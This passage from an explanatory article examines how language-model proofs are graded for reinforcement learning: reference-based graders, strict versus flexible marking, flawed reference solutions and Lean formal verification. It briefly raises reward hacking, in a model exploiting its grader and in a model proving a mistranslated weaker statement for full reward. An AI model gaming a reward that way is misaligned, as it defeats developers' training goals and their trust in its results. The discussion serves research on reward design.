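| ProofGrader | Reference solution and scheme based on it | Match to equivalent steps | Evaluation and choosing among proofs |
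| RefGrader, milestone version | Closest of several solutions | Credit for equivalent statements, but contradictions are errors | Evaluation |
| QED-Nano's grader | Scheme only | Match to equivalent steps, but penalize omissions | Training reward |

Strict rules seem to help weaker graders more than strong ones. When Ma and colleagues switched from flexible to strict instructions, the average error fell from 1.34 to 1.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.37 to 1.27 for o4-mini. It rose from 0.96 to 1.10 for o3, the best grader of the three, which began scoring too low. A weak grader may accept a flawed, unfamiliar argument because it can't find the mistake, so requiring the listed steps prevents more errors than it causes. The best current models are much stronger than these graders, so their developers should have less reason to use strict rules.

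The effect of strict grading on training depends on which attempts lose points. Suppose all 16 attempts are valid and deserve 7 points, but half use the official method and half use another. If the grader deducts 2 points from every attempt, they all get the average score, and training favors neither method. If it deducts 2 points only from the second group, the average is 6. Attempts using the official method then score one point above average and the others one point below, so training makes the second method less likely even though every proof was correct.

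Qu and colleagues measured their grader's errors relative to the average for each problem, which is the right approach for this kind of training. But as with the process reward models, the grader could have a low average error and still judge unusual proofs poorly.

Reinforcement learning, combined with a method for reasoning in stages, still raised the model's score on Ma and colleagues' problems from 33.3% to 44.9%, although its score on another set of olympiad problems hardly changed (39.5% to 40.0%). An experienced evaluator who read a sample of the proofs found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit the grader and described the proofs as well structured and easy to follow.

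The evaluator also noticed that the model strongly preferred heavy computation in geometry. Qu and colleagues suggest that current reinforcement learning may encourage this style, and they want training methods that explore a wider range of approaches. If the official solutions favor neater geometric arguments, as they often do, strict grading evidently didn't make the model copy them. A model can settle into a narrow style without imitating the reference, because training reinforces whatever already earns points.

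### When the reference is wrong

A reference with the wrong answer can be worse than one that shows only one route, because it penalizes every correct solution instead of just putting unusual proofs at a disadvantage.

Training data sometimes contains flawed references. Qu and colleagues took some of their problems from a mathematics forum, where they often found questionable problem statements, conflicting solutions and reference proofs with major gaps. They used another language model to find and remove the affected problems.

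Professional mathematicians also leave gaps in proofs. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced that they had finished the proof classifying the finite simple groups, which runs to many thousands of pages. The part about one class, the quasithin groups, was incomplete until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004. The theorem was true all along, but a grader that compared proofs line by line with the earlier version could have penalized a complete proof for including the missing argument.

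ProofGrader's instructions for writing marking schemes require the model to treat the official solution as "fully correct and authoritative" and not to claim that it contains errors or gaps. This stops a weak model from reporting faults that don't exist in a good solution, but it also means that a real fault can pass into the scheme. Competition solutions are usually reliable because many people have read them, but forum solutions are less reliable. When a strong model disagrees with the reference, developers could check both before they calculate a reward.

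### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof can be checked without comparing it to a reference proof. In Lean, the proof language mentioned in the previous section, a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms, the theorem's assumptions or earlier results.

The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, and there is more than one way to prove it. One proof shows that the formula is true for 1, and that if it is true for any number it is also true for the next. Another writes the sum twice, once forward and once backward, so that each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, and then halves the total. The two proofs share hardly any steps, so a model rewarded for matching the first would get no credit for most of the second, even though the proof checker Lean accepts both.

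Rewarding proofs that a proof assistant's kernel accepts is about as close as any reward comes to a pure test of validity. Checking a reference proof this way can also expose its gaps, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. Faithfulness matters less here than in medicine, because a valid proof establishes its theorem however the model found it, whereas a medical model's explanation can mislead a doctor if the model relied on something else.

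Ma and colleagues studied proofs in ordinary language partly because automatic translation into formal language was unreliable in 2025. They also point out that most people teach and research mathematics in ordinary language.

People still have to check that a formal statement means what its author intended, because the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If someone translates "every even number greater than 2" as "some even number greater than 2", a model can easily prove the weaker statement and receive full reward. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof.

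A reward for a finished formal proof also gives no partial credit, so an attempt that lacks one small argument scores the same as an attempt with no useful ideas. Developers can divide a theorem into smaller results and reward each one, but if people choose those results from a known proof, the reward again favors that proof's route.

The kernel also doesn't test whether anyone can understand the proof. It accepts both a short argument that explains why a theorem is true and a very long calculation that no one can follow. Ma and colleagues likewise graded proofs only for correctness, not for clarity or elegance. Developers who want proofs that people can learn from will need readers to judge them, and those readers may find some methods clearer simply because they already know them.
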